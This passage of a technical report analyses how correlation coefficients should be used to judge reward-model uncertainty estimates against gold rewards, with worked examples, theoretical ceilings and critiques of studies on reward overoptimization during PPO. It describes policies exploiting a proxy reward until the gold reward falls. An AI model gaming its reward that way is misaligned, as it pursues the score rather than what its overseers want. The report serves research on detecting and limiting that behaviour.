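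Banerjee and colleagues measured how much of an ensemble's disagreement disappears when one looks at the difference between two responses' rewards instead of a single reward. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on about 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and trained ten linear reward heads on top. They then computed the variance across the heads on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, both for the preferred response's reward and for the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards.

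| RewardBench category | Mean variance, preferred response | Mean variance, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads disagreed equally but independently about the two responses, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a single reward. For reasoning that would be 9.4, about a hundred times the measured value. Roughly 99% of the disagreement about a reasoning response is therefore common to both responses, compared with 72% for chat (calculated here, assuming equal variances for preferred and rejected responses). Chat has the lowest variance in the first column and the highest in the second, so a rank correlation over all four categories could differ considerably depending on which variance is used as the uncertainty score.

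Some of the common part may not be an arbitrary offset. If two solutions to a problem are nearly identical, so are their embeddings, and each head will misjudge both in the same way. The heads also share a frozen network, so these percentages may not hold for ensembles of separately trained models.

To remove the offsets, one can subtract each member's mean reward over reference responses to the same prompt from that member's rewards, then compute the spread. For the error in the reward difference between two responses, the matching uncertainty score is the standard deviation of r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′) over the members. Adding the two responses' spreads isn't a substitute. In the reasoning category, that sum would be about 4.3, while the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.3 (calculated here).

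### Gap, overestimate or gold reward

Even when the proxy and gold rewards are on a common scale, uncertainty can be correlated with three different quantities: the overestimate (the proxy reward minus the gold reward), the gap (the absolute value of the overestimate), or the gold reward itself. Gleave and Irving correlated ensemble variance with an unsigned error. Bukharin and colleagues correlated uncertainty with the gold reward, and found almost no relation among ordinary responses but a strong negative one among adversarial responses.

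The paper by Bukharin and colleagues also uses the symbol U for two different scores, first the standard deviation of the rewards from several models, and then R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the reward from the model under attack and R₂ is the reward from a second model. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ that large, the second score is close to a multiple of −R₂, so it would correlate negatively with the gold reward whenever R₂ is a reasonable measure of quality, and that correlation would be little evidence about uncertainty.

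The gold reward equals the proxy reward minus the overestimate. If all responses in a sample have the same proxy reward, the most overestimated ones therefore have the lowest gold rewards, and uncertainty's correlation with the gold reward is exactly the negative of its correlation with the overestimate. If the proxy also scores every response too high, the overestimate equals the gap. Heavy optimization can bring a sample close to both conditions, but ordinary responses from the starting policy usually meet neither. Suppose some of those responses are garbled, and both reward models correctly score them very low. An uncertainty score that is high for garbled text will correlate negatively with the gold reward, even though the gap on these responses is small.

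The gap is the right measure for testing whether uncertainty indicates the size of errors. The overestimate is more relevant to a penalty that lowers uncertain rewards, because lowering the reward of a response that the proxy already underrates makes the error worse.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall on six responses

Suppose six responses, in order of increasing uncertainty, have these values:

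| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Rank of uncertainty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank of gap | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves:

r = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √( Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² ),

where ū and ḡ are the means. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Here it is 3.565 / √(0.975 × 17.708) = 0.86.

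Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to the ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of response i. The differences are −2, 1, −2, 2, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 14. With N = 6 this gives ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.60.

Kendall's τ compares responses two at a time. A pair is concordant if the response with the higher uncertainty also has the larger gap, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

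τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2).

Six responses form 15 pairs. Four are discordant: the gap of 0.4 comes before 0.1 and 0.3, and the gap of 0.7 comes before 0.3 and 0.6. The other 11 are concordant, so τ = (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47.

τ translates directly into a probability. In a randomly chosen pair, the two orders agree with probability (1 + τ)/2, which is 73% here. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, who use τ to test a reward model for robots, accordingly explain a value of 0.5 as 75% of pairs in the right order. (They describe these as consecutive pairs, but their formula runs over all pairs.)

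ρ has no equally simple reading. It weights disagreements by their size in ranks, so a response that moves from first place to last lowers ρ far more than a swap of two neighbours. The two coefficients also run on different scales. For two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33 (calculated here). A τ of 0.33 in one paper may therefore describe just as strong a relation as a ρ of 0.48 in another.

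Small changes to the example show how the coefficients differ:

| Change to the six responses | ρ | τ | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Largest gap is 50 instead of 5.0 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Sixth response left out | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Variance instead of standard deviation as uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Overestimate instead of gap, sixth response underrated | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.80 |

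Raising the largest gap from 5.0 to 50 doesn't change the ranks, because it was already the largest. Pearson's correlation barely changes either, because it now depends almost entirely on the uncertainty of the response with that gap. As the gap grows further, the correlation approaches 0.83. If that response's uncertainty were slightly below average, Pearson's correlation would be near zero or negative, however well the other five responses matched.

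Leaving out the sixth response halves ρ. Using ranks limits how much one extreme response can affect ρ, but in a sample of six the effect can still be large. In larger samples a single response matters much less, though a group of extreme ones can still dominate the result.

In the last row, the proxy overrates the first five responses by the amounts in the first table but scores the sixth 5.0 too low. The absolute gaps are unchanged, but the overestimate of the sixth response becomes −5.0, the lowest of all, and both rank correlations turn negative. The uncertainty scores therefore order the sizes of the errors fairly well but would be a poor basis for a penalty.

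### Ties

Exact ties are rare when both variables come from networks with continuous outputs, but they can occur when best-of-n produces the same short answer many times or when an uncertainty score has only a few levels. Rewards from a language model that grades from 1 to 10 also have ties.

For Spearman's ρ, tied responses share the average of the ranks they occupy. The shortcut formula with dᵢ² is then inexact, so ρ has to be computed as Pearson's correlation between the ranks. If a method labelled the first three responses in the example "low" and the other three "high", their uncertainty ranks would be 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5. The correct ρ is 0.29, while the shortcut gives 0.37 (calculated here).

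Kendall's τ-b handles ties by changing the denominator:

τ-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T_u)(C + D + T_g) ).

T_u is the number of pairs tied only in uncertainty, and T_g the number tied only in the gap. τ-b excludes pairs tied in both variables, and it equals τ when there are no ties. With the labels "low" and "high", six pairs are tied in uncertainty, six are concordant and three are discordant, so τ-b = 3/√(15 × 9) = 0.26. Dividing by all 15 pairs would give 0.20.

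τ-b only partly corrects for ties. If one variable splits the sample evenly into "high" and "low" responses and the other has no ties, τ-b can't exceed about 0.71 in a large sample, even if every "high" response has a larger gap than every "low" one. If only one response in twenty is "high", the limit is 0.31 (calculated here). Krack and colleagues encountered a similar effect with another tie-corrected version of Kendall's coefficient, which fell from 0.82 to 0.47 on a new task where the true reward was mostly binary. They attributed the drop to runs in which the true reward was almost always zero while the predictions varied. Comparing the τ-b of a three-level score with that of a continuous score is therefore unfair, and it is better to report the number of ties.

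### Changes of scale that matter

ρ and τ ignore any increasing transformation of the uncertainty scores or of the finished gaps. The scale of the proxy is a different matter, because it enters before the subtraction. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the uncertainty scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4, the same as the correct gaps. Then ρ is 1 with the correct gaps and −0.5 with the raw ones (calculated here). No transformation of the finished gaps can repair this, since the information about which part was error and which was scale is gone.

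An uncorrected offset can change what the coefficient measures. Suppose three responses have overestimates of −1, 0 and 0.5, so their gaps are 1, 0 and 0.5. If the proxy has an additional offset of 2, the gaps become 1, 2 and 2.5, which rank the responses in the same order as the overestimates. An offset of −2 makes the gaps 3, 2 and 1.5, which reverses that order. The coefficient may then measure how uncertainty correlates with the overestimate or its negative instead of the gap, and the sign can differ between prompts.

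Both the offset in the gap and the offsets between ensemble members need correcting before the correlation is computed, even if it is computed separately for each prompt. The gap contains an absolute value, so a constant offset can reorder gaps within a single prompt, as the example with three responses shows. Offsets between ensemble members can also reorder the spreads, through the covariance term. Correlations between rewards within a prompt don't have this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, sampled five completions per prompt at intervals during reinforcement learning and used Spearman's ρ to measure how similarly two reward models ranked them. Adding a constant to all five rewards from one model leaves their order, and therefore ρ, unchanged.

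### Sampling error and confidence intervals

A coefficient from a finite sample varies by chance. If uncertainty and gap were unrelated and all responses independent, ρ would have a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.03 for 1,000 responses. With only six responses, a τ of 0.47 or more would arise by chance 14% of the time (calculated here), because 98 of the 720 possible orders of the six gaps have at most four discordant pairs.

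Responses to the same prompt are not independent. A prompt on an unusual topic may raise both the uncertainty and the gap of all its responses, so a hundred more responses to it would add little new evidence. If values from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, an average over 1,000 prompts with ten responses each is only as precise as an average over about 2,700 independent responses (calculated here). The effect on rank correlations is similar, and treating all responses as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

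A bootstrap over prompts accounts for the dependence between responses to the same prompt. Each repetition draws P prompts at random with replacement from the P prompts in the sample and includes all responses to each prompt as many times as it was drawn. The new sample is then ranked from scratch and the coefficient computed. The middle 95% of the results from a few thousand repetitions give a 95% confidence interval. If the scale factor or the prompt means are estimated from the same responses, each repetition has to estimate them again. Prompts drawn more than once produce exact ties, which average ranks and τ-b can handle. The method also works for pairs of responses, where a single response may appear in many pairs.

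To compare two uncertainty scores, one should compute each score's correlation with the gap on the same bootstrap samples and look at the interval for the difference. Both correlations use the same gaps and share much of their random variation, so they can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap widely.

Many studies report a p-value with the coefficient. It is usually the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the true correlation were zero, so a small value suggests only that the correlation isn't zero. With 10,000 independent responses, a ρ of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.003, even though uncertainty and gap put only about 51% of response pairs in the same order (calculated here from the relation between ρ and τ for normal variables). If many responses share a prompt, the standard formula makes the p-value too small.

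The interval from a bootstrap over prompts reflects only variation in the prompts and their sampled responses, with the proxy, the ensemble and the gold model held fixed. Training another ensemble with new seeds would change both the spreads and the gaps. Measuring this effect on the coefficient requires training several ensembles and computing the coefficient for each.

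## Why a perfect uncertainty score does not reach a correlation of one

Even if a method gave every response exactly the right uncertainty, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the gap would be well below 1, and often below 0.5, because an uncertainty score describes the typical size of an error, while the gap is the size of one particular error. This would be true even with a million independent responses and every scale and offset corrected.

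### One error is one draw

The usual model writes the error of a response as

error = σ · z,

where σ is the typical size of the error and z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Statisticians call errors heteroscedastic if σ differs from one response to another. A perfect uncertainty score equals σ for every response. The gap is σ|z|, so it also depends on |z|, about which the score contains no information. Among responses with σ = 1, half have a gap below 0.67, 8% have a gap below 0.1, and 5% have a gap above 1.96 (calculated here).

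The gap can be treated as a random draw, even though each response has a fixed gap under a given proxy, because responses with the same σ have different errors. The variable z describes how those errors vary. Training the proxy again with another seed and another sample of comparisons would also give the same response a new error. The average gap over many such proxies would be proportional to σ.

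Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated ten points with increasing σ in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of ways to evaluate uncertainty estimates in chemistry. When they drew one error for each point, Spearman's ρ between σ and the absolute error was 0.56. It rose to 1.0 when they averaged the absolute error over 100 draws per point.

To reach a correlation of 1 with individual errors, a score would have to predict both σ and |z|. Anyone who knew the exact size of the gap between the proxy and gold rewards could narrow the gold reward down to two values, the proxy reward plus or minus the gap, which is far more than an uncertainty estimate can be expected to provide. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) accordingly rejects perfect ranking, often called the "oracle", as an unrealistic standard.

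### How often the more uncertain response has the larger gap

The ceiling is easiest to derive for Kendall's τ, which compares responses in pairs. Suppose one response has a typical error of σ and another has kσ, with k ≥ 1. The more uncertain response has the larger gap if k|z₂| > |z₁|, or equivalently if |z₁|/|z₂| < k.

Plot |z₂| on the horizontal axis and |z₁| on the vertical one. Because z₁ and z₂ are independent and normal, every direction from the origin between 0 and 90 degrees is equally likely. The condition holds if the angle with the horizontal axis is less than arctan(k). Its probability is therefore arctan(k) divided by π/2, or (2/π) · arctan(k). A concordant pair counts +1 towards τ and a discordant pair −1, so the expected contribution of the pair is

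(4/π) · arctan(k) − 1.

| Ratio k | Probability that the more uncertain response has the larger gap | Expected contribution to τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 63% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.87 |

When one response is twice as uncertain as another, it still has the smaller gap 30% of the time. The expected τ for a sample is the average contribution over all its pairs, so it depends on how much σ differs between responses.

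For example, suppose an uncertainty score correctly assigns σ = 1 to half the responses and σ = 2 to the other half. In a large sample, half of all pairs contain one response from each half and contribute 0.41 on average. The other pairs are tied in uncertainty and contribute nothing, so τ is about 0.20 without a correction for ties. The tie-corrected τ-b divides this by √0.5 and is about 0.29, and Spearman's ρ is about 0.35 (calculated here).

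### The ceiling depends on the range of σ

When σ varies continuously, logarithms turn the product σ|z| into a sum:

log gap = log σ + log |z|.

Let s be the standard deviation of log σ over the responses. The variance of log |z| is π²/8, about 1.23, and it doesn't depend on σ. If σ and z are independent, the covariance between log σ and log gap is s², and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

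correlation(log σ, log gap) = s / √(s² + π²/8).

This is a Pearson correlation. It approximates ρ but doesn't equal it, because the distribution of log |z| has a long tail towards very small gaps, which affect Pearson's coefficient more than ranks. The following values assume that log σ is normally distributed (ρ and τ calculated here by numerical integration):

| s | Correlation of the logarithms | ρ | τ |
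|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

With s = 0.5, about two thirds of the responses have a σ between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median. Even with this considerable range, a perfect score reaches a ρ of only about 0.45. Rasmussen and colleagues consider a range in which the highest uncertainties are about three times the lowest realistic for chemical data. In their simulation with σ between 0.5 and 1.5, ρ was 0.31.

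If σ is the same for all responses, s is 0 and so is the expected correlation. A method that correctly gave nearly the same uncertainty to every response would have a coefficient near zero for any sample size. It would look as bad as a method with random scores, even though its scores would correctly show how far the proxy reward can be trusted.

Weather forecasters knew about this limit by the 1990s. They run an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread to measure uncertainty. In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) argued that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and skill, and that the correlation should be larger where the spread changes more from day to day. In operational forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, they found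 that regional differences in the spread-skill relationship were linked to how much the spread varied from day to day in each region.

Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, put typical values of s for weather ensembles at 0.3 to 0.5. They also cite Houtekamer's 1993 result that the Pearson correlation between σ itself and the absolute error can't exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80, however much σ varies. Rank correlations have no such limit. If σ ranged over enough orders of magnitude, almost every pair would have a very large k, and ρ and τ would approach 1.

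### A wedge instead of a line

A scatter plot of gap against σ shows why the coefficient stays low. The points form a wedge that starts near the origin and opens to the right. At each σ, about 95% of the points lie between zero and 2σ, and 0.3% lie above 3σ. The average gap rises along the line 0.80σ, but individual points scatter widely around that line.

The upper left of the plot is almost empty, while the lower right has many points. Low uncertainty therefore narrows down the size of a single gap more than high uncertainty does. At σ = 0.2 practically no gap exceeds 1, but at σ = 2, 38% of the gaps are still below 1 (calculated here). Pernot (2024) likewise describes the link between errors and uncertainties as not symmetric in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*. For a reward model, a penalty on uncertain responses will therefore also apply to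 many that the proxy scores correctly, even if the uncertainty score is perfect.

The wedge can be hard to recognise when only a few responses have a high σ. The crowded left side then contains more of the rare large values of |z|, while the right side may have too few points to reach its full height. Logarithmic axes make the pattern clearer by turning the wedge into a rising band of constant vertical width.

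### Noise from small ensembles

So far the score has equaled σ, but an ensemble only estimates σ, from one value per member. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward-model ensembles typically have between 3 and 10 members. With K members, the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members.

To see what this does to the correlation, assume an ideal ensemble like the one Grimit and Mass simulate, where the members and the truth are all independent draws from the same normal distribution. The logarithm of the ensemble spread is then log σ plus noise with variance

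v = ψ′((K − 1)/2) / 4,

apart from a constant. Here ψ′ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. This gives v = 0.41 for three members, 0.16 for five and 0.06 for ten. For normal draws, the spread is independent of the mean, so the noise in the spread is unrelated to the error of the ensemble mean. The correlation of the logarithms becomes

s² / √((s² + v)(s² + π²/8)).

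| s | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | σ known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Small ensembles lose the most correlation where σ varies little. In calculations made for this report, five members reach about 60% of the correlation possible with the exact σ at s = 0.3, and 93% at s = 1. A score computed from a single model, such as a confidence width from the last layer, doesn't have the sampling noise of a small ensemble, so it can get a higher coefficient than a five-member ensemble even if the ensemble's disagreement would be the better measure with unlimited members. The members of real ensembles also share error, which their spread doesn't include and which can lower the correlation further.

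### Regression research with known errors

In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles, distances to the training data, predicted variances and other uncertainty methods on five molecular datasets. They assumed, as in the model above, that the error is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and computed ρ between uncertainty and absolute error. They did not expect ρ = 1, because a prediction with high uncertainty can still be accurate by chance.

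None of the methods Hirschfeld and colleagues tested ranked errors well on every dataset. On a dataset measuring how readily molecules dissolve in fat, ρ ranged from −0.17 to 0.34, and they concluded that no method did particularly well. The negative values indicate a problem, but 0.34 would be close to the ceiling if the true σ varied about threefold, as in the simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues. Without an estimate of how much σ varied in this dataset, we can't tell whether the best method was mediocre or nearly perfect.

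In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call Spearman's ρ "in general unsuitable" for evaluating uncertainty. They built four synthetic datasets in which a number y depends on a single input x. The first has constant noise, the second has noise whose standard deviation changes with x, the third mixes two different curves, and the fourth leaves a range of x out of the training data. They trained two kinds of model on each dataset and also computed every measure for the true distribution that generated the data.

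With constant noise (s = 0), the true distribution had a ρ of 0.008 on 1,000 test points, which is correct because ρ should be near zero in this case. The result for changing noise is harder to explain. The true distribution had a ρ of only 0.028 when the standard deviation was 0.4 · |cos(1.5πx)|, with x between −1 and 1. If x is spread evenly over that range, the expected value is about 0.54 (calculated here), and the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

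Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues attribute the low value to points near x = 0, which have similar uncertainties but very different errors. Such pairs lower ρ, as the small contribution at k = 1.1 shows, but the many pairs with larger ratios should keep it far above zero. In the same paper, removing the points with the highest uncertainty step by step shrank the remaining errors much more than it did with constant noise, which also indicates that the uncertainties ordered the errors to some extent. The reported values of ρ therefore look like a computational mistake and shouldn't serve as ceilings. The claim that ρ converges to zero as the test set grows is also doubtful, because with more data ρ should settle at the value determined by the distribution of σ. The constant-noise result is still a sound objection, though Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues expect perfectly uniform noise to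 be rare in practice.

### Each dataset needs its own ceiling

Recent papers often use ρ without giving the maximum that a perfect uncertainty score could reach. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) calls it a standard metric and treats ρ = 1 as perfect agreement. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) argues that because ρ ignores the scale of the uncertainties, it isolates how informative they are. That is reasonable for comparing scores on the same errors, but between datasets ρ also changes with the range of σ. A perfect score would get ρ = 0.30 on responses with s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.69 on responses with s = 1.

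Without a common standard, researchers have interpreted similar values differently. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one study that took coefficients from 0.2 to 0.65 as evidence that uncertainty is a useful indicator of error, and another that obtained 0.52 and warned against relying on the order of the uncertainties.

They use simulation to estimate the ρ that a perfect uncertainty score would be expected to reach. For each data point, they draw an error from a normal distribution with the predicted uncertainty as its standard deviation, then compute ρ between the uncertainties and the absolute values of the simulated errors. They typically repeat this 1,000 times and use the average ρ as a reference value. For a model of how molecules divide between oil and water, the observed ρ was 0.11 and the reference was 0.19. For a model of ionization energies, the observed ρ was 0.41 and the reference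 was 0.56. The second observed ρ is almost four times the first, but the two are much closer as percentages of their reference values, at 58% and 73% (calculated here).

Weather researchers have proposed a similar correction. *Verifying relationship between ensemble forecast spread and skill*, a set of slides on rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra river basin, calls the raw correlation misleading and recommends a normalized version.

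The simulated reference is a ceiling only if the uncertainties used in the simulation are right. In one of Rasmussen's tests, the observed ρ was 0.23 but the reference was 0.13, because the uncertainties covered too narrow a range. After recalibration widened the range, the reference rose to 0.24, while the observed ρ stayed the same because the order hadn't changed. Many uncertainty scores for reward models need such a calibration before anyone can simulate errors from them. An unknown constant factor, like the b in Zhang's confidence width, doesn't affect s. But using the variance instead of the standard deviation doubles s, and a score based on the overlap between reward distributions doesn't provide a σ.

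Simulating errors from a small ensemble's spread gives a ceiling that is too high, because noise makes the spread vary more than σ does. With five members and s = 0.5, the standard deviation of the log spread is 0.64. Treating the spread as the true σ would give a ceiling of 0.50 for the correlation of the logarithms, although an ideal five-member ensemble reaches only 0.32. Even if σ were constant, this procedure would give 0.34 instead of 0 (calculated here). Subtracting v from the variance of the log spread gives a better estimate of s², provided the members' rewards are roughly normal.

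### When the errors are not normal

The ceilings above also depend on the distribution of z. Pernot tested the normal assumption on nine published datasets of chemical predictions by dividing each error by its uncertainty, which would give a standard normal distribution if the assumption were right. For seven or eight of the datasets, it clearly didn't. Most had heavier tails, with more very small and very large values.

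Heavier tails make |z| more variable and lower the ceiling. If z follows a Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, Pernot's alternative to the normal, the correlation of the logarithms at s = 0.5 falls from 0.41 to 0.40. With 3 degrees of freedom it is 0.38 (calculated here). These changes are small, but Pernot found that the choice of distribution noticeably affected how well the observed coefficients agreed with their references. He concludes that if the distribution is unknown, one can only check that the coefficient is positive, and that it makes little sense to compare coefficients from different datasets. This seems too strict when the plausible distributions all give similar ceilings, as they do here. Computing the reference with both a normal and a heavy-tailed distribution shows how much it depends on the choice.

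Heavy tails can also come from a flaw in the uncertainty score. Suppose the errors are normal, but the score misses part of the variation in σ. Responses with the same score then have different values of σ, and their errors together have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to these errors and simulating the reference from it lowers the ceiling, which makes the score look better than it is.

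The assumption that errors average zero matters more for reward models. Suppose the proxy overrates responses by 3σ on average, with a standard deviation of σ around that average. The gaps then vary much less in proportion to σ, and the ceiling for the correlation of the logarithms at s = 0.5 rises from 0.41 to about 0.76 (calculated here). Such one-sided errors are more likely after heavy optimization than among ordinary responses from the starting policy. A higher coefficient on optimized responses could therefore come from the change in errors rather than from a better uncertainty score.

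## What experiments with gold reward models have measured

In experiments where the reward is known, published correlation coefficients range from −0.70 to 0.99. The use of different uncertainty scores explains only part of this range, because the studies also correlated different quantities over different kinds of response.

### Bagged ensembles on pairs of summaries

The earliest correlations come from Gleave and Irving, who used an "oracle" the way later studies use a gold model. They fine-tuned their reward models from small versions (117 million to 1.3 billion parameters) of Gopher, a DeepMind language model. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network, but each had its own random last layer and its own selection of the training data, in which each comparison was equally likely to count twice or not at all. This approach is called bootstrap aggregating, or bagging.

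They first tried the ensemble on active learning, which uses the model to choose which comparisons people should label. They selected up to 4,096 comparisons of Reddit summaries from a pool of 92,858. For each selection, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used a rule to pick one, such as the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. None of the rules did significantly better than picking at random.

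The uncertainty estimates or the selection rules may have been poor, or all comparisons may have been about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving tested the estimates directly against the oracle. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities with the KL divergence from the oracle's probabilities. Spearman's ρ between the two was 0.25 for ensembles of 3 and 0.36 for ensembles of 42. If the ranks are related as they would be for normal variables, the more uncertain of two pairs has the larger error about 58% of the time with 3 members and 62% with 42 (calculated here). Larger reward models did slightly better, and bagging made no significant difference.

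The probabilities were well calibrated. When Gleave and Irving sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, the share of correct predictions in each bin was close to the stated confidence. Good calibration is compatible with the low ρ. A model that gives its preferred summary a 62% chance on every pair, and is right on 62% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the pairs it has misjudged. Calibration concerns total uncertainty, and in these data much of that is disagreement among labellers. Even with the full training set, the 417-million-parameter model matched the labellers' choices on only 62% of test pairs.

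Working with probabilities also builds some correlation into the result. Suppose the members' reward differences for a pair have variance V, and the error in the reward difference is δ. For small V and δ,

variance of the probabilities ≈ [p(1 − p)]² · V, and KL divergence ≈ p(1 − p) · δ²/2,

where p is the probability that the first summary wins. Both contain p(1 − p), which is largest for near ties, so they would correlate somewhat even if V were unrelated to δ. At p = 0.95 this factor is a fifth of its value at p = 0.5. The effect is probably small here, because calibrated models with an accuracy of 62% must give most pairs a probability fairly close to 0.5. Still, the correlation with a gap in reward could be different.

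### How low is 0.36?

Gleave and Irving consider the estimates unreliable because the uncertainty explains at most 13% of the variance in the ranks of the errors (0.36² ≈ 0.13). But even a perfect uncertainty score wouldn't explain 100%, and the growth of ρ with ensemble size gives a rough estimate of the maximum.

The spread of three members is a noisy estimate of the true spread, and the noise lowers the correlation more when the true spread varies little. The rise in ρ from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42 is about what one would expect if the logarithm of the true spread had a standard deviation of 0.6. If the typical error varied by the same amount, a perfect uncertainty score would have a ρ of about 0.5. This suggests that the 42-member ensemble fell perhaps a quarter short of the attainable correlation, a smaller shortfall than comparing 0.36 with 1 would imply. The calculation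 is this report's own and only a rough guide, because it treats the members as independent draws from a normal distribution.

The same calculation suggests that much larger ensembles would help little, because 42 members already remove nearly all the sampling noise. Under these assumptions ρ would level off at about 0.37, although Gleave and Irving extrapolated from their results that thousands of members might be enough. To raise ρ further, the members would have to differ in other ways. Gleave and Irving suspect that they are too similar because they all come from one pretrained model, and they propose pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with T5, but without a known reward, so their experiments don't show how much it would raise ρ.

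### Uncertainty during PPO

Gleave and Irving used existing summaries and did not optimize a policy against their reward models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues tracked several uncertainty scores while a policy overoptimized a proxy reward (*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, NeurIPS 2024).

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on two datasets. Anthropic HH contains 170,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected response from an AI assistant. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. The gold models had 13 billion parameters and the proxies 7 billion, and all were Meta's LLaMA models or derived from them. The gold model labelled the comparisons for the proxy by drawing each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. The researchers then mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. The proxies reached a validation accuracy of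 0.69 on Anthropic HH and 0.76 on TL;DR. If the extra noise had also reversed 30% of the validation labels, even a perfect proxy could have agreed with only about 70% of them, so the 0.76 was presumably measured on labels without that noise.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with PPO for 1,500 steps, setting the KL penalty to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimization. Every 10 steps, they logged the generated responses and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and three uncertainty scores: the confidence width from the proxy's last layer, the spread across three 7-billion-parameter reward models, and the spread across three 3-billion-parameter ones. The smaller ensemble has 9 billion parameters in total, roughly comparable to the single 7-billion-parameter proxy.

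On both datasets the proxy reward climbed while the gold reward eventually fell, and the last-layer width generally rose with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues report these Pearson correlations between uncertainty and the difference between gold and proxy reward:

| Uncertainty score | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer confidence width | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Spread of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
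| Spread of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

They conclude that the last-layer width captures the discrepancy between the two rewards, and does so better than an ensemble of similar total size.

### What a correlation of 0.99 can mean

Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether each point in this calculation is a single response or an average over the responses from one training step. The points are probably averages. If they were single responses, a coefficient of 0.994 would mean that uncertainty accounts for 98.8% of the variance in the difference, so two responses with the same uncertainty would have nearly the same error. If errors average zero, Pearson's correlation can't exceed 0.80 even when the uncertainty score equals σ exactly. One-sided errors raise that limit, but 0.994 would still require the error to be almost proportional to the uncertainty on every response. With one average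 per logged step, each dataset would have 150 points.

Uncertainty and gap can correlate almost perfectly when averaged over batches, even if they barely correlate across single responses. Suppose they are unrelated among the responses from any one step, each with a standard deviation of 1, but their averages rise together over the run, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between steps. The correlation over all single responses is then 0.20, but the correlation between averages of 64 responses, the batch size in this experiment, is 0.94 (calculated here). The higher correlation arises because uncertainty does rise as the policy gets worse, but in this example uncertainty can't help identify the overrated responses within a batch.

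Two quantities that both increase during training will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated. If one grows in proportion to the number of steps and the other in proportion to the square root of that number, their Pearson correlation is 0.98 (calculated here). A score that only counted steps might therefore have done about as well as the last-layer width. The 150 points are also far from independent, since the policy changes little in 10 steps.

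Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence in an appendix, where they compare when the last-layer width and the variance of a Gaussian process increase during training. On TL;DR, the Gaussian process became much more uncertain between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold rewards were still similar, while the last-layer width did not increase much. Because a step count would also have risen in this period, the result suggests that the last-layer width measures more than the length of training, though it compares only two curves on one dataset.

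It is also unclear how much of the difference between the rewards is error. Zhang and colleagues plot both rewards on one axis and don't mention rescaling them, so a proxy with a wider scale could make the difference grow while the policy was still improving. They don't say whether they took absolute values before averaging. If they averaged first, positive and negative errors cancelled, and the coefficient describes the average overestimate rather than the average size of the gap.

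### The small ensemble on TL;DR

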